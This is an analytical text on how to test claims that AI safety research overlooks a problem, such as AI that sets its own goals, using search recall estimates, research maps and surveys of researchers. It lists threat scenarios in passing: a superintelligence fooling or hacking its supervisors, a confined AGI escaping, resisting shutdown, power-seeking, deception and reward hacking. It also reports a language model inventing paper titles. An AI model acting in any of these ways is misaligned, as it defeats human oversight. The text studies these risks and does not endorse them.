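The test is awkward to apply to an absence claim, because a known relevant work would already refute the claim. The benchmark set therefore has to consist of near misses, such as papers on goal autonomy or reflective stability that meet two of the three conditions for self-generated goals. Near misses that the searcher knows about are probably easier to find than an unknown work in unfamiliar terms, so the measured recall is likely to be too high. Lagisz and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective way to tell whether a benchmark set is representative. It helps if a critic chooses the set and keeps it from the searcher. If the searcher then adds words to catch the works the query missed, the next test needs new works, because the revised query will do well on the old ones whatever its true recall.

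### Comparing two searches

A searcher can also estimate recall without a list of known works. Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature searches* (Spoor, Airey and colleagues, 1996) applied this method to publications.

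Suppose one search finds 40 relevant works, a separate search finds 30, and 20 works appear in both. The second search found 20 of the first one's 40, or half. If it finds half of all relevant works, and it found 30, there must be about 60 in total:

```
40 × 30 / 20 = 60
```

Together the searches found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 distinct works, which is about 83 percent of 60.

That figure is less precise than it looks. Spoor and colleagues also give a formula for small samples, with a margin of error. For these numbers, the estimated total is 59.5, with a 95 percent interval from about 50 to 70, so the two searches may have missed anywhere from no works to about 20. Their own test gave a much tighter result. They searched a database and went through the issues by hand to find reports of randomised trials in ten years of one diabetes journal, and estimated that the two methods together had missed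 2 trials out of 160.

The method assumes that a work found by the first search is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second. If both searches favour the same works, the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too small. Suppose that 100 relevant works exist, of which 60 use standard terms and 40 use terms that neither searcher thinks of. The first search finds 40 of the 60, and the second finds 30, or half. About 20 works will therefore appear in both, as before, and the formula again gives a total of 60. But the searchers have found only about 50 of the 100 works, and they can't tell from the three counts that the 40 using other terms exist.

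The estimate can also be too high. If one person searches only robotics journals and the other only forums, they may find just five works in common, and the formula then gives 40 × 30 / 5 = 240 works, most of which may not exist. For blind-spot claims, shared gaps are the bigger worry, because two people who know the field through its best-known papers will tend to choose the same search terms. It is better to give the second search to someone from another discipline, or to have one person search by keyword while the other follows citations.

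Capture-recapture suits shortage claims best, because it estimates the number in dispute. If both searches for an absence claim find nothing, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate. The two searchers can still compare their near misses to estimate recall roughly, with the same caution as for a benchmark set.

### Zero in a sample

Some claims about a field rest on a sample of papers instead of a search. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that alignment research almost entirely lacks independent verification, based on a pilot study of ten papers. Four were about training models on human feedback, three about safety evaluation and red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave), two about how models work internally, and one about robustness. Navaie checked whether each paper cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external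 red-team study of its central claim. None did, and Navaie reports a 95 percent interval of 0 to 27.8 percent for the share of papers that do.

The upper end comes from a method known as the Wilson interval. It keeps every possible true rate *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error for *n* papers is √(p(1 − p)/n). When the observed rate is zero, the highest rate that qualifies satisfies:

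```
p = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)
p² = 3.84 × p(1 − p)/n
p = 3.84 / (n + 3.84)
```

For ten papers this is 3.84 / 13.84, or 27.8 percent. As a check, if 27.8 percent of all papers cited such verification, none of ten random papers would cite it about 4 percent of the time (0.722^10).

Navaie concludes that the practice "cannot be common in alignment research", even allowing for some under-counting. Whether the bound supports this depends on what "common" means, since it would rule out a practice found in half of all papers but not one found in a quarter.

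The bound also holds only for a random sample. Navaie's registered plan specifies a stratified random sample of at least 30 papers, coded by two people, but the pilot's ten papers are not described as a random draw from the field. Only one person coded them, and the interval does not account for coding errors. If that person recognised only half of the real cases, the bound on the true rate would double to about 56 percent.

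A more basic problem is that a paper can rarely cite an independent replication of its own central claim, because other teams usually attempt one only after the paper comes out. So a low count would be likely even in a field that often replicated its results. Answering the question would require looking at later work on each paper's claim.

The pilot is better read as a reason to run the full study than as evidence about the whole field. Navaie makes a similar point elsewhere in the paper, calling the figures indicative. If the full study finds zero in 30 papers, the bound will fall to 11 percent. Getting it below 5 percent would take at least 73 papers.

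A small random sample cannot support a claim that no relevant work exists. *When to stop reviewing* describes reviewers who read a random 100 out of 10,000 records and multiply up to estimate how many are relevant. If they find none in the 100, the upper Wilson bound on the proportion of relevant records is 3.7 percent, so 370 of the 10,000 could still be relevant.

### Work that no public search can reach

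Some relevant work may not be public, so a public search can't find it. AI companies do research that they never publish, and researchers share drafts and memos with only a few colleagues. Some people also keep an idea to themselves, for instance because they think it would help others build dangerous systems.

Neither a benchmark set nor capture-recapture can show how much work is private, since both rely on works that outsiders can find. The private share has to be guessed separately. Suppose that, if anyone has described the problem, there is a 30 percent chance that they did so only in private. A search that finds 80 percent of public work then has a 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 percent chance of finding a description if one exists. Starting from even odds that one does, an empty result leaves a 31 percent chance, compared with 17 percent if all work were public. Even a perfect search of public work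 would leave a 23 percent chance.

Navaie proposes that when researchers withhold part of their work, a public log should record what they held back, why, and when someone will review the decision. A searcher could then at least learn that there was withheld work to ask about.

Claimants can avoid this difficulty by limiting the claim to public work before anyone searches. This makes the claim easier to test but weaker, because the field may have thought of the problem without publishing anything about it. If the claim also covers private work, someone at a company may reply that colleagues wrote about the problem years ago. That reply makes it more likely that such work exists, but it doesn't refute the claim on its own, because nobody can check a memo they haven't seen against the definition. Showing a dated copy to one outsider whom both sides trust would settle the question.

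## Reading annual reviews and maps of research agendas

Annual reviews and maps of research agendas already sort much of the alignment literature, so they are a good place to look for work that might refute a claim that a problem has been overlooked. Finding no such work there is much weaker evidence that the problem gets no attention, because the mapmakers may have set a scope that excludes relevant work, missed it in their search, or used categories that hide it.

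The main example is again the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, which the research organisation Arb produces. It sorts papers and posts into research agendas, which are lines of work spanning several papers or groups that share a method or an aim. Agendas range in organisation from Anthropic's closely coordinated research on "circuits", the parts of a network that carry out particular computations, to "iterative alignment", the adjustment of models through further training, which the reviewers describe as enormous and leaderless.

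### How the Shallow Review is made

The third edition covers the year to 30 November 2025. According to *Methodology*, the reviewers considered for inclusion every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, and every paper by about 120 AI safety researchers. They also considered all Alignment Forum posts, all LessWrong posts filed under "AI", and links from four people's reading lists, a year of Twitter and several conferences.

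Annual reviews and maps of research agendas cover people who use the field's vocabulary or whom the reviewers already know. A roboticist who has never used the phrase "AI safety" might have written a paper about machines that invent their own goals, but reviewers would probably include it only if someone in the field had shared it.

The reviewers drafted their list of agendas early, using the previous year's list, their own expertise and the first papers they collected. They then sorted papers into it, splitting or merging agendas as they went. They also tried having a language model derive the categories from the papers, but were unimpressed by the results. Drafting the categories first is a sensible way to handle thousands of links, but it makes it easy to file an unusual paper under the familiar agenda it most resembles.

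*Methodology* gives two sets of figures for how many links the review started and ended with. One passage gives more than 2,000 and about 700, and another gives more than 3,000 and about 800. The first pair may be left over from an earlier stage of the work. Neither pair can be used to calculate a rejection rate, because the reviewers added many links by hand after the language model had filtered the candidates.

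The reviewers asked ten friends in AI safety to read the draft, which was about 80 pages long, and then asked 50 technical researchers for quick comments on their own specialities. Specialists are good at spotting mistakes in agendas they know, but they may not notice that an agenda outside their speciality is missing.

The review still contained mistakes. The reviewers call their work shallow because they are not specialists in most of what they covered and spent only about two hours on each entry. After publication, someone from AE Studio, a company whose agenda is to find good but overlooked ideas, pointed out that a language model appeared to have invented the three titles listed for its work, although the links were correct. A critique listed alongside them did not seem to exist. A title in a map therefore needs the same checking as one that an AI assistant suggests.

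### More links, or a bigger field?

The 2023 edition had about 200 links, the 2024 edition about 300 and the 2025 edition about 800. The reviewers explain the increase by saying "We looked harder and the field has grown", and they put the growth at around 20 percent a year. At that rate, a search as thorough as the one in 2024 would have found about 360 links in 2025. The rest of the rise came from looking harder or including more kinds of work, so the link counts overstate how much the field grew.

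The same figures put a rough ceiling on the recall of the 2024 edition. Suppose the 2025 edition found everything there was to find:

```
relevant works in 2025:  800
relevant works in 2024:  800 / 1.2 = 667
recall in 2024:          300 / 667 = 45%
```

If the 2025 edition missed some works, recall in 2024 was even lower. This assumes the reviewers applied the same standards in both years, which they probably didn't quite do, since the 2025 edition has new sections on company labs, systems of several AI agents, and the written rules that companies give their models. The growth rate is also rough, and the reviewers don't specify whether it refers to people or papers. If the number of papers grew by 50 percent instead, the ceiling would be 56 percent.

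A search of the 2024 edition may well have missed half of the relevant work, so finding nothing there on a problem doesn't show that nobody was working on it.

A better way to measure growth is to run the same query in the same database for each year, so that a rise cannot come from searching harder. It may still come from a change in vocabulary, if researchers who used to write about "robustness" now put "AI safety" in their abstracts.

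### What the 13 problem tags count

The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) counts the agendas that might help with each of 13 problems. The problems come from a 2023 list by a researcher known as davidad, and the reviewers present them as one view of the field. Several concern superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
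| Goals learned in training carry over wrongly to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence can fool human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence can hack the software that supervises it | 13 |
| Agents with very different goals seek the same subgoals (instrumental convergence) | 8 |
| A confined AGI might escape | 8 |
| Agents have reasons to resist shutdown or modification (the problem of corrigibility) | 6 |
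| The process that averts catastrophe should be fair and sane | 4 |
| People cannot bargain as equals with a superintelligence | 3 |
| Humanlike minds or goals are not necessarily safe | 3 |
| Someone else will deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| Averting catastrophe may itself require dangerous capabilities | 1 |
| The plans required may be too complex for people to understand | 0 |

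Each tag in this table records the reviewers' best guess about which problem an agenda would affect if it succeeded. Misgeneralized goals have almost five times as many tags as corrigibility, but this doesn't mean they get almost five times as much work. An agenda that is unlikely to succeed can have as many tags as one that is nearly finished. The counts also overlap, adding up to 128 for about 70 agendas.

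Agendas also vary greatly in size, though the table counts each as one. The reviewers guess that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment, mostly in the teams that train commercial models. The leader of Dovetail, a small theoretical group, put its average size in 2024 at two people. In 2025, the reviewers listed 44 papers and posts for sparse coding, a way of breaking a network's internal activity into interpretable pieces, and two for Scientist AI, a proposal for powerful systems that model the world without acting in it.

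Researchers may disagree with the tags reviewers give their work. Dovetail's leader asked the reviewers to remove the tag about bargaining with a superintelligence, explaining that the group hoped to understand most of the problems better, not to solve them. The reviewers removed it. Similar misunderstandings may remain if other groups never checked their tags.

The zero in the last row is the entry most likely to mislead, because it seems to show that nobody has worked on the problem. In the 2024 edition, the reviewers had already set this problem aside as largely outside their scope. The short description under the heading is also about plans too complex for humans to verify directly, and the review does include work on that difficulty. For example, it lists six outputs on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can get trustworthy work from systems they don't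 trust. The reviewers presumably tagged these outputs with another problem, such as fooling human supervisors.

The three agendas for "someone else will deploy an unsafe superintelligence first" are a similar case. Much of the work on that problem is in policy and strategy, which the review excludes. One commenter on the 2024 edition said his own research was aimed directly at this problem but was "not really" technical AI safety.

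The running example has no row of its own. A paper about an AGI that reasons its way to a new goal might get the tag for misgeneralized goals, the tag for humanlike minds, or no tag. The count in the top row would be 29 agendas whether they contained ten such papers or none.

An agenda's description can also give a different impression from its name. The *Inoculation prompting* entry in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety (2025) describes a method that asks a model to misbehave mildly during training, so that it does not learn to misbehave more generally. One of the method's assumptions is "assume no mesaoptimisers", meaning that mesa-optimization does not happen. The method may still be useful, and someone counting research on unintended goals might include it, but it sets aside one of the main ways a system could acquire such a goal.

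### What the review leaves out

Because the review is about technical work, it leaves out misuse, policy, strategy, AI rights, general capability tests and society's resilience to accidents, so you can't use it to judge how much work these topics get. It also uses only public information, mostly papers and blog posts.

The reviewers say they try to include early-stage work but generally fail, and "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning things someone can already write a paper about. If a field has missed something, the first people to notice will probably describe it badly, in a comment or a rambling post, before anyone knows how to turn it into a research project. The review is least reliable for this kind of work, which seriously limits its use for checking blind-spot claims. The reviewers also warn that leaving out a paper or a researcher is not strong evidence against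 their relevance.

Reviewers can leave out even work they already know. A researcher commented that his agenda, "Social-instinct AGI", had been in the 2023 edition but was missing from the 2024 one, and the reviewers added a section. Another reader commented on the same post that, as far as they could tell, the list had left out almost nothing.

The correction depended on a researcher who read the review, noticed the gap and spoke up. A philosopher who doesn't read LessWrong is less likely to do that, and if nobody works on a problem, there is no researcher to point out that it is missing. Public comments therefore mainly help the review cover work by people already connected to the field.

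By 2025, what appears to be the same line of work was called "Brainlike-AGI Safety" and had moved from the group of methods for controlling AI to the group for building it safely. Someone who searched the three editions for "social-instinct" might conclude that the idea had appeared, vanished, returned and died out.

### A catalogue of other people's lists

MIT's AI Risk Repository catalogues dangers rather than research agendas. Its project lead, Peter Slattery, worried that decision-makers using incomplete overviews would "develop collective blind spots" (quoted in ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*), so he and his colleagues collected other people's lists of AI risks, which they call frameworks. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

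They found 43 of the frameworks through database searches, citations and early suggestions from experts, and the other 31 through later recommendations. For the database searches, they used a machine-learning tool that learned from their decisions and showed them the most promising records first. They checked it against four key papers they already knew. Three turned up, but the tool had placed the fourth several thousand records further down, which they attributed to a bug. When they switched to a different model, the fourth paper was among the first two records. Without those known papers, they might have stopped too soon without realising it.

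The 1,725 entries cover fewer than 1,725 separate dangers, because many frameworks list the same ones and some divide them much more finely than others. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), nine frameworks added in April 2025 brought in about 600 categories of risk, whereas nine added that December brought in about 200. The growth from roughly 770 categories in August 2024 to 1,725 therefore does not mean that researchers discovered a thousand new risks.

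The obvious subdomain for the running example is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". When the Repository held 65 frameworks, Slattery and colleagues found this subdomain in 48 percent of them, or about 31, and it made up 7 percent of the risks. Nine more frameworks have since been added. If the earlier classifications still stand, the share in the 74-framework version is between 42 percent, if none of the nine includes the subdomain, and 54 percent, if all of them do. For comparison, the 74 frameworks cover an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains, so the average subdomain appears in about a third of them.

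The subdomain is much broader than its name, so its appearance in about half of all risk lists doesn't show that half of them mention self-generated goals. It covers any AI system that acts against ethical standards or the goals of its designers or users, even if the system has never reasoned about what it wants. The definition includes behaviour that people may introduce during development, for instance through goal misgeneralization or reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. It also mentions systems that seek power or spread copies of themselves.

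Even the definition varies slightly. In the published paper, misaligned behaviour may result in an AI using dangerous capabilities to seek power. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, it may result *from* an AI using them. The two versions differ on whether using dangerous capabilities is a consequence of misaligned behaviour or one of its causes, so the definition is a poor guide to where a system's goals come from. Some of the 272 surveyed experts also disputed the wording of this category.

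The individual frameworks can be just as broad. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* summarises one with a category called "AGIs being given or developing unsafe goals". The word "developing" suggests that the framework's authors had thought of something like the running example. But the category also covers goals that people supply, and the label doesn't explain how an AGI would develop one. The category is a good reason to read the underlying paper, but it isn't enough to refute the absence claim.

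Slattery and colleagues wanted broad classifications, so they excluded documents that focus on a single category of risk from the Repository. This matters a great deal for blind-spot claims, because a hundred papers devoted entirely to self-generated goals would add nothing to the count. AI welfare appears in only two frameworks, or 3 percent, but that figure measures how often general lists of risks include AI welfare, not how many people study it.

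In the Shallow Review, a language model left out relevant work, but automatic classification can also find coverage that isn't there. The MIT AI Risk Repository team had a language model rate about 1,000 governance documents, mostly from the United States, for how well they covered each subdomain. The team found that the model tended to overstate the coverage of documents that contained governance-related language.

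### A list of what to do next

A priority list is another kind of map, showing what a group of people think researchers should do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) came out of a meeting in May 2026. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society. Its writers started from the International AI Safety Report and earlier priority lists, then revised the draft over several rounds of comments to reflect points of broad agreement. It covers four areas of technical research: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling them once they are in use, and making society more resilient. Resilience became a separate area in 2026 because growing numbers of incidents had persuaded the writers that prevention was not enough.

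If a priority list describes a problem in enough detail, it refutes the claim that nobody has thought of it. It may also support the claim that the problem gets too little work, since people seldom call for more work on a problem they think already gets plenty. A problem's absence from the list is harder to interpret. Perhaps no contributor had thought of it, or perhaps 20 had raised it and the other 80 disagreed. A document meant to reflect consensus tends to leave out problems that only a minority take seriously, and claims about blind spots often concern such problems.

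Several of the priorities on loss of control would be useful against an AGI with self-generated goals, including tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, ways to keep a model's written reasoning honest and readable, and checks on AI systems that supervise other AI systems. But these would help just as much if the goals came from training, so someone making the framing claim could accept them all and still argue that the step in which a system works out a new goal is missing.

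The glossary gives that person a little more support. It defines alignment as making AI meet intended "behaviour, goals, and values", and adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. If researchers mostly study what systems do, they may pay less attention to where goals come from. But this is a brief aside in a table that defines the document's terms, so the framing claim still needs evidence about how particular texts explain wrong goals.

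The three maps are not independent, so a problem's absence from all three is weaker evidence that it was overlooked than three separate failed searches would be. Stephen Casper was a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus and co-wrote the Repository paper. The Shallow Review lists the Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report among related maps, and the Singapore Consensus drew on that same report. People who read each other's lists can easily miss the same problem.

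### Checking a claim against a map

The following procedure works for any of these maps, though the details depend on how its makers organised it.

1. Check the scope before looking for the problem. The Shallow Review stops at November 2025, so a claim made in October 2026 requires a separate search of the last ten months. If the map excludes the kind of work that could refute the claim, such as policy papers or papers about a single risk, a blank there is not evidence for the claim.

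2. Find the nearest categories, and expect more than one. For self-generated goals, the Shallow Review has the tag for misgeneralized goals, but also agendas on the values that models turn out to have, on the foundations of agency, and on "tiling agents", which concerns how to stop an aligned system from modifying itself into an unaligned one. In the Repository, the searcher can narrow the subdomain to risks that an AI system causes after deployment. This filter is imperfect, because it records when the risk occurs and not when the system acquired its goal.

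3. Read the entries instead of counting them. The Repository's database makes this fairly quick, because it gives quotations and page numbers for each risk. A searcher can test each passage against the three conditions for self-generated goals and open the original if the passage is too short to decide. It is also worth looking through the leftovers. Slattery and colleagues could not place 219 of their 1,725 entries in any subdomain, mostly because the entries were too vague or did not fit their definition of a risk, but an unfamiliar problem might be among them.

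4. Compare editions, and follow people and papers as well as category names. Between 2024 and 2025 the Shallow Review's team changed their main division from understanding and controlling AI to whether a method looks inside the model. An agenda may therefore have moved or changed its name while the same people carried on with the same work. If its count fell, the searcher should check where its papers went before concluding that interest had declined.

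5. Look among the inactive agendas. The Shallow Review's team keep a list of agendas and organisations with no public output that year, and a "Graveyard" for those they know to be inactive. An old paper from the Graveyard refutes an absence claim as well as a new one does. For a shortage claim, the searcher also needs to find out why the work stopped, since researchers may have found the problem too hard, run out of money or moved on to something else.

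## Asking researchers which dangers they have in mind

Searches and maps can only find concerns that somebody has written down. Researchers may have others that they have only discussed with colleagues or never written up, and the obvious way to learn about those is to ask. In November 2022, members of DeepMind's AGI safety team published *Threat Model Literature Review*, a summary of ten threat models, which are accounts of how AI systems come to be built and then cause serious harm. One of the ten, by Rohin Shah, has no link to an earlier source because nobody had described it in public before, so even a perfect search a month earlier would have missed it.

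### Four things a survey can measure

A survey can measure whether researchers have heard of a problem, think it is likely, want more work on it, or work on it themselves. Writers can easily quote one of these results as though it were another.

| What the survey measures | Typical question | Use in checking a blind-spot claim |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Have you come across this problem, and where? | Gives leads that could refute an absence claim |
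| Likelihood | How probable is it? | Helps to judge how much work the problem warrants |
| Priority | Should more people work on it than do now? | Shows whether researchers themselves see a shortage |
| Work | How much of your time do you spend on it? | Gives the amount of work for a shortage claim |

Almost any combination of answers is possible. Someone may know a problem well and consider it very unlikely, or consider it likely but think that enough people already work on it. Someone else may want far more work on it but do none because their employer pays them to do something else. Priority can also be broken down further. In a survey, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy asked separately how important each research area was and how much progress extra effort would bring.

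### The 20 percent for "other scenarios"

In August 2020, a team sent an online survey to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 of them (56 percent) replied. The team asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects on a similar scale, and to estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to be the cause:

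- a single AI system with hostile goals quickly takes over the world;
- many AI systems seek influence because training accidentally taught them to;
- AI systems pursue targets that are easy to measure instead of what people care about;
- AI makes a war between humans worse;
- people deliberately misuse AI.

The median estimates for these five ran from 10 to 12.5 percent. The median for a sixth option, "other scenarios", was 20 percent. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up.

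So at least in 2020, researchers had concerns that a literature search could not have found. The 20 percent is hard to interpret, though, because it covers everything not on the list, perhaps dozens of scenarios with a percent or so each. Respondents who gave the same number may have been thinking of completely different things. The team published only a shortened version of the results and offered the full version to people who explained why they wanted it. Anyone checking a blind-spot claim about that period should ask for the full version, because a respondent may have described the supposedly overlooked problem in a comment.

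Respondents also disagreed more than the medians suggest. For each scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 percent or more, while 96 percent of respondents gave at least one scenario 10 percent or less. Their median confidence in their answers was only 2 on a scale from 0 (picked at random) to 6 (completely certain). Outliers are often more useful than the median for checking a blind-spot claim. If one researcher in 75 thinks an unusual scenario is the most likely cause of catastrophe, that person has probably thought about it and may be able to point to something written about it.

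Here too, respondents' familiarity with a scenario didn't show how likely they thought it was. Sixty-nine percent said they now thought the hostile-takeover scenario less likely than when they entered the field, though they obviously hadn't forgotten about it. The team also observed that this scenario had received far more scrutiny than the other four, even though respondents found all five about equally likely. Together, those two facts are a reasonable start on an argument that the other four have received too little research.

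We can learn very little from the survey about self-generated goals. In the influence-seeking scenario, the goal comes from training, but the takeover scenario doesn't specify where the hostile goal comes from. A respondent who pictured an AGI reasoning its way to a new goal could therefore have counted it under takeover or under "other".

### What one team agreed on

*Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022), the companion post to DeepMind's literature review, sorts the ten threat models by the source of the problem and the path to catastrophe. The two sources are specification gaming, in which people reward the wrong behaviour during training, and goal misgeneralization. The path is either a system that seeks power, because power helps with almost any goal, or harmful interactions among many systems that society depends on and cannot easily stop. Five of the ten combine both sources with power-seeking.

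Two cells in the resulting grid contain only question marks, because no threat model in the review linked goal misgeneralization to harmful interactions among many systems. The post invites readers to fill this gap. A grid can show which combinations of its rows and columns are missing, but not whether it needs another column. For example, a goal that a system worked out for itself after training would have to go under goal misgeneralization or be left out.

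*Threat Model Literature Review* contains a phrase that sounds like the running example. It summarizes a scenario by Paul Christiano in which an AI system "could develop internal goals of its own". But it then explains that the goals would come from training, which searches through a huge number of possible systems. Training may settle on a system that wants influence, because such a system has good reason to do what its overseers ask while it is weak. The scenario is close to the running example but doesn't match it, because the system does not reach this goal by reasoning while it runs.

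The team then tried to agree on its own threat model. Its members asked what the most likely story would be if misaligned AI had caused an existential catastrophe. In the story they settled on, a large model trained further on human feedback acquires a wrong goal, mostly through goal misgeneralization. It then seeks power and hides what it is doing, and important people fail to understand the warning signs.

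A reader commented that this story had more steps than it needed. He argued that training on human feedback already rewards a model for deceiving the people who give the feedback, so a disaster could happen without the model planning to gain power. A co-author of the post replied that he guessed the odds were perhaps 20 to 1 that a catastrophe from misalignment would involve explicit deception. Both men knew the same scenarios but disagreed about which was likely, and a survey of which scenarios researchers know would not have detected that disagreement.

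Researchers asked for the most likely story will also leave out dangers they know about but consider less likely, or too far off to work on. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's later position in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They name the same two sources of misalignment, but they also discuss goal drift. A model that reasons powerfully while running might improve the concepts it uses to understand the world, and its goals might change because they depended on the old concepts. This is much closer to self-generated goals than anything in the 2022 consensus.

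Shah and colleagues chose not to address goal drift directly, because models' reasoning seemed far too weak to cause it. They recommended monitoring how well AI systems learn new things as they run. As one sign of weakness, they cited performance on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) has since reported a verified score of 97.5 percent for that model on the original version. ARC-AGI therefore no longer shows this weakness, although a high score on puzzles doesn't prove that a model can overhaul its own concepts.

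If a survey in 2025 had asked this team for the main sources of misalignment, the team would presumably have named specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. A critic could then have wrongly concluded that the team had never considered an AI system whose reasoning changes its goals.

### Knowing the idea but not its name

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed people on how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 took part.

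| Term | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than people) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) | 77% |
| Markov random fields, a specialised tool in machine learning | 41% |
| Logistic regression, a basic one | 2% |

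The machine-learning terms are a useful comparison because they show that experts don't know every specialised term in their own field either. The survey's abstract is risky to quote on instrumental convergence. It gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of the idea, but in the results 21 percent knew it well or fairly well, and others had heard of it.

Field also described a related idea in plain words, and 51 percent of participants agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs. This isn't quite the same as instrumental convergence, which explains why a system with some other goal would want to protect itself. But if the same people answered both questions, at least 30 percent of them agreed with the statement without knowing the term well. Just as a search for one term misses papers that use another, a survey that asks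 about "instrumental convergence" or "self-generated goals" by name will miss people who know the idea in other words.

Another statement was that future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives. Of the people who knew instrumental convergence well, 29 percent agreed, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research, but the difference could also arise because people who already worry about AI choose to read about it. Participants in the survey also read one of four short passages about AI or technological risk and then rated the statements again. Their opinions hardly changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments.

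The numbers are also unreliable. If 23 of the 111 participants knew instrumental convergence well, the share among all 1,090 could in principle be anywhere from 2 to 92 percent, depending on the people who didn't answer. The true share is surely far below 92 percent, and Field notes that people interested in AI safety may have been keener to respond, which would put it below the participants' 21 percent. The comparison between professions is even less reliable, because the safety researchers' average ratings seem to come from just seven people. To two decimal places, all nine averages are whole numbers of sevenths.

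### More work than what?

In a February 2026 survey, people attending a summit on existential risk rated whether the community should direct much less (−2), less, more or much more (+2) of its resources to each kind of risk. The attendees were described as leaders and key thinkers in existential risk and AI safety, and 59 of them agreed to share their answers.

AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power permanently, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, a slight preference for less work. That preference came almost entirely from respondents who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards more work.

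A score near zero is best read as "about the right amount now". A very serious problem can get that score if many people already work on it, so the −0.14 doesn't mean that these people considered misaligned AI unimportant. Their median probability for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent. One respondent wrote that all the issues deserved much more support and that their ratings therefore reflected which ones seemed most neglected.

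One reader raised two objections. The first was that the question was ambiguous. Some people may have assumed the community had extra resources and voted for more of everything, while others may have assumed a fixed budget, where more for one risk means less for another.

He also objected to the choice of participants. In his view, the organisers invited people who largely shared one outlook and gave them memos by well-known members of the same group, several of which argued for work on AI-enabled takeover. The organisers then polled these people, he said, and presented the result as what leaders in the field believe. He guessed that the invited group represented about 30 percent of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

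The organiser replied that the effect was real but weaker than he claimed. Soon after the memos were posted, the organisers had begun ranking them by attendees' votes, and the ones about risks from *aligned* AI had done very well. Many attendees would already have had views on these questions, and many had probably answered before reading the memos or the full agenda, though the organiser didn't have complete data on that.

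Timestamps could settle part of this dispute. If people who answered before the memos appeared rated AI-enabled takeover as highly as people who answered later, the memos did not produce the result. Timestamps can't show whether the invitations skewed it. Another commenter named five schools of thought about AI risk, and an attendee judged that about two and a half of them were decently represented at the summit. The commenter proposed a better test of a guest list, which was to check whether the organisers had invited each school's sharpest critics of the majority view. Anyone using a survey to look for a blind spot could apply that test to its sample.

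### Three percent or 40 percent

Researchers at University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand, and Karanam reports the results in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Existential risk came up in 3.4 percent of the answers, compared with 10.6 percent for malicious use, 9.9 percent for misuse and 8.8 percent for misinformation.

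AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed thousands of machine-learning researchers, asked directly for the probability of extinction. According to Field, roughly 40 percent of its respondents gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10 percent chance.

Both results could be true of the same people. Someone who thinks there is a 15 percent chance that AI will kill everyone this century, and who sees fake videos every day, may answer "misinformation" when asked what worries them most. The open question measures what comes to mind first, so leaving out a danger doesn't show that a person has never thought of it or considers it unlikely. The direct question has the opposite weakness, because people who have never thought about extinction will still give a number when asked for one. The two surveys also sampled different populations, so the wording can't explain the whole difference.

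The 3.4 percent also depends on how the team drew its categories. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0 percent), "advanced AI" (2.0 percent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 percent) separately from existential risk. Together, the four come to 10.4 percent, almost the same as malicious use, the largest category. The real total is probably somewhat lower, because an answer could fall into several categories. Karanam acknowledges that more respondents worried about alignment and control than about extinction, but a reader who sees only the headline figure will miss that.

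Lists have a different problem, which is that people may understand the same words differently. For example, the 272 experts who rated the risk of AI pursuing its own goals disagreed about what that phrase covers, so an average of their ratings combines answers to different questions. We know this only because respondents could explain their answers in writing, so any question with fixed options should have a comment box.

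### What nobody in the sample sees

The main objection to using surveys in this way is that insiders can't report a problem that none of them has noticed. This is correct, and a larger sample of the same people won't help. If a share *q* of researchers would mention a problem, the chance that at least one person in a random sample of *n* mentions it is:

```
P(at least one mention) = 1 − (1 − q)^n
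```

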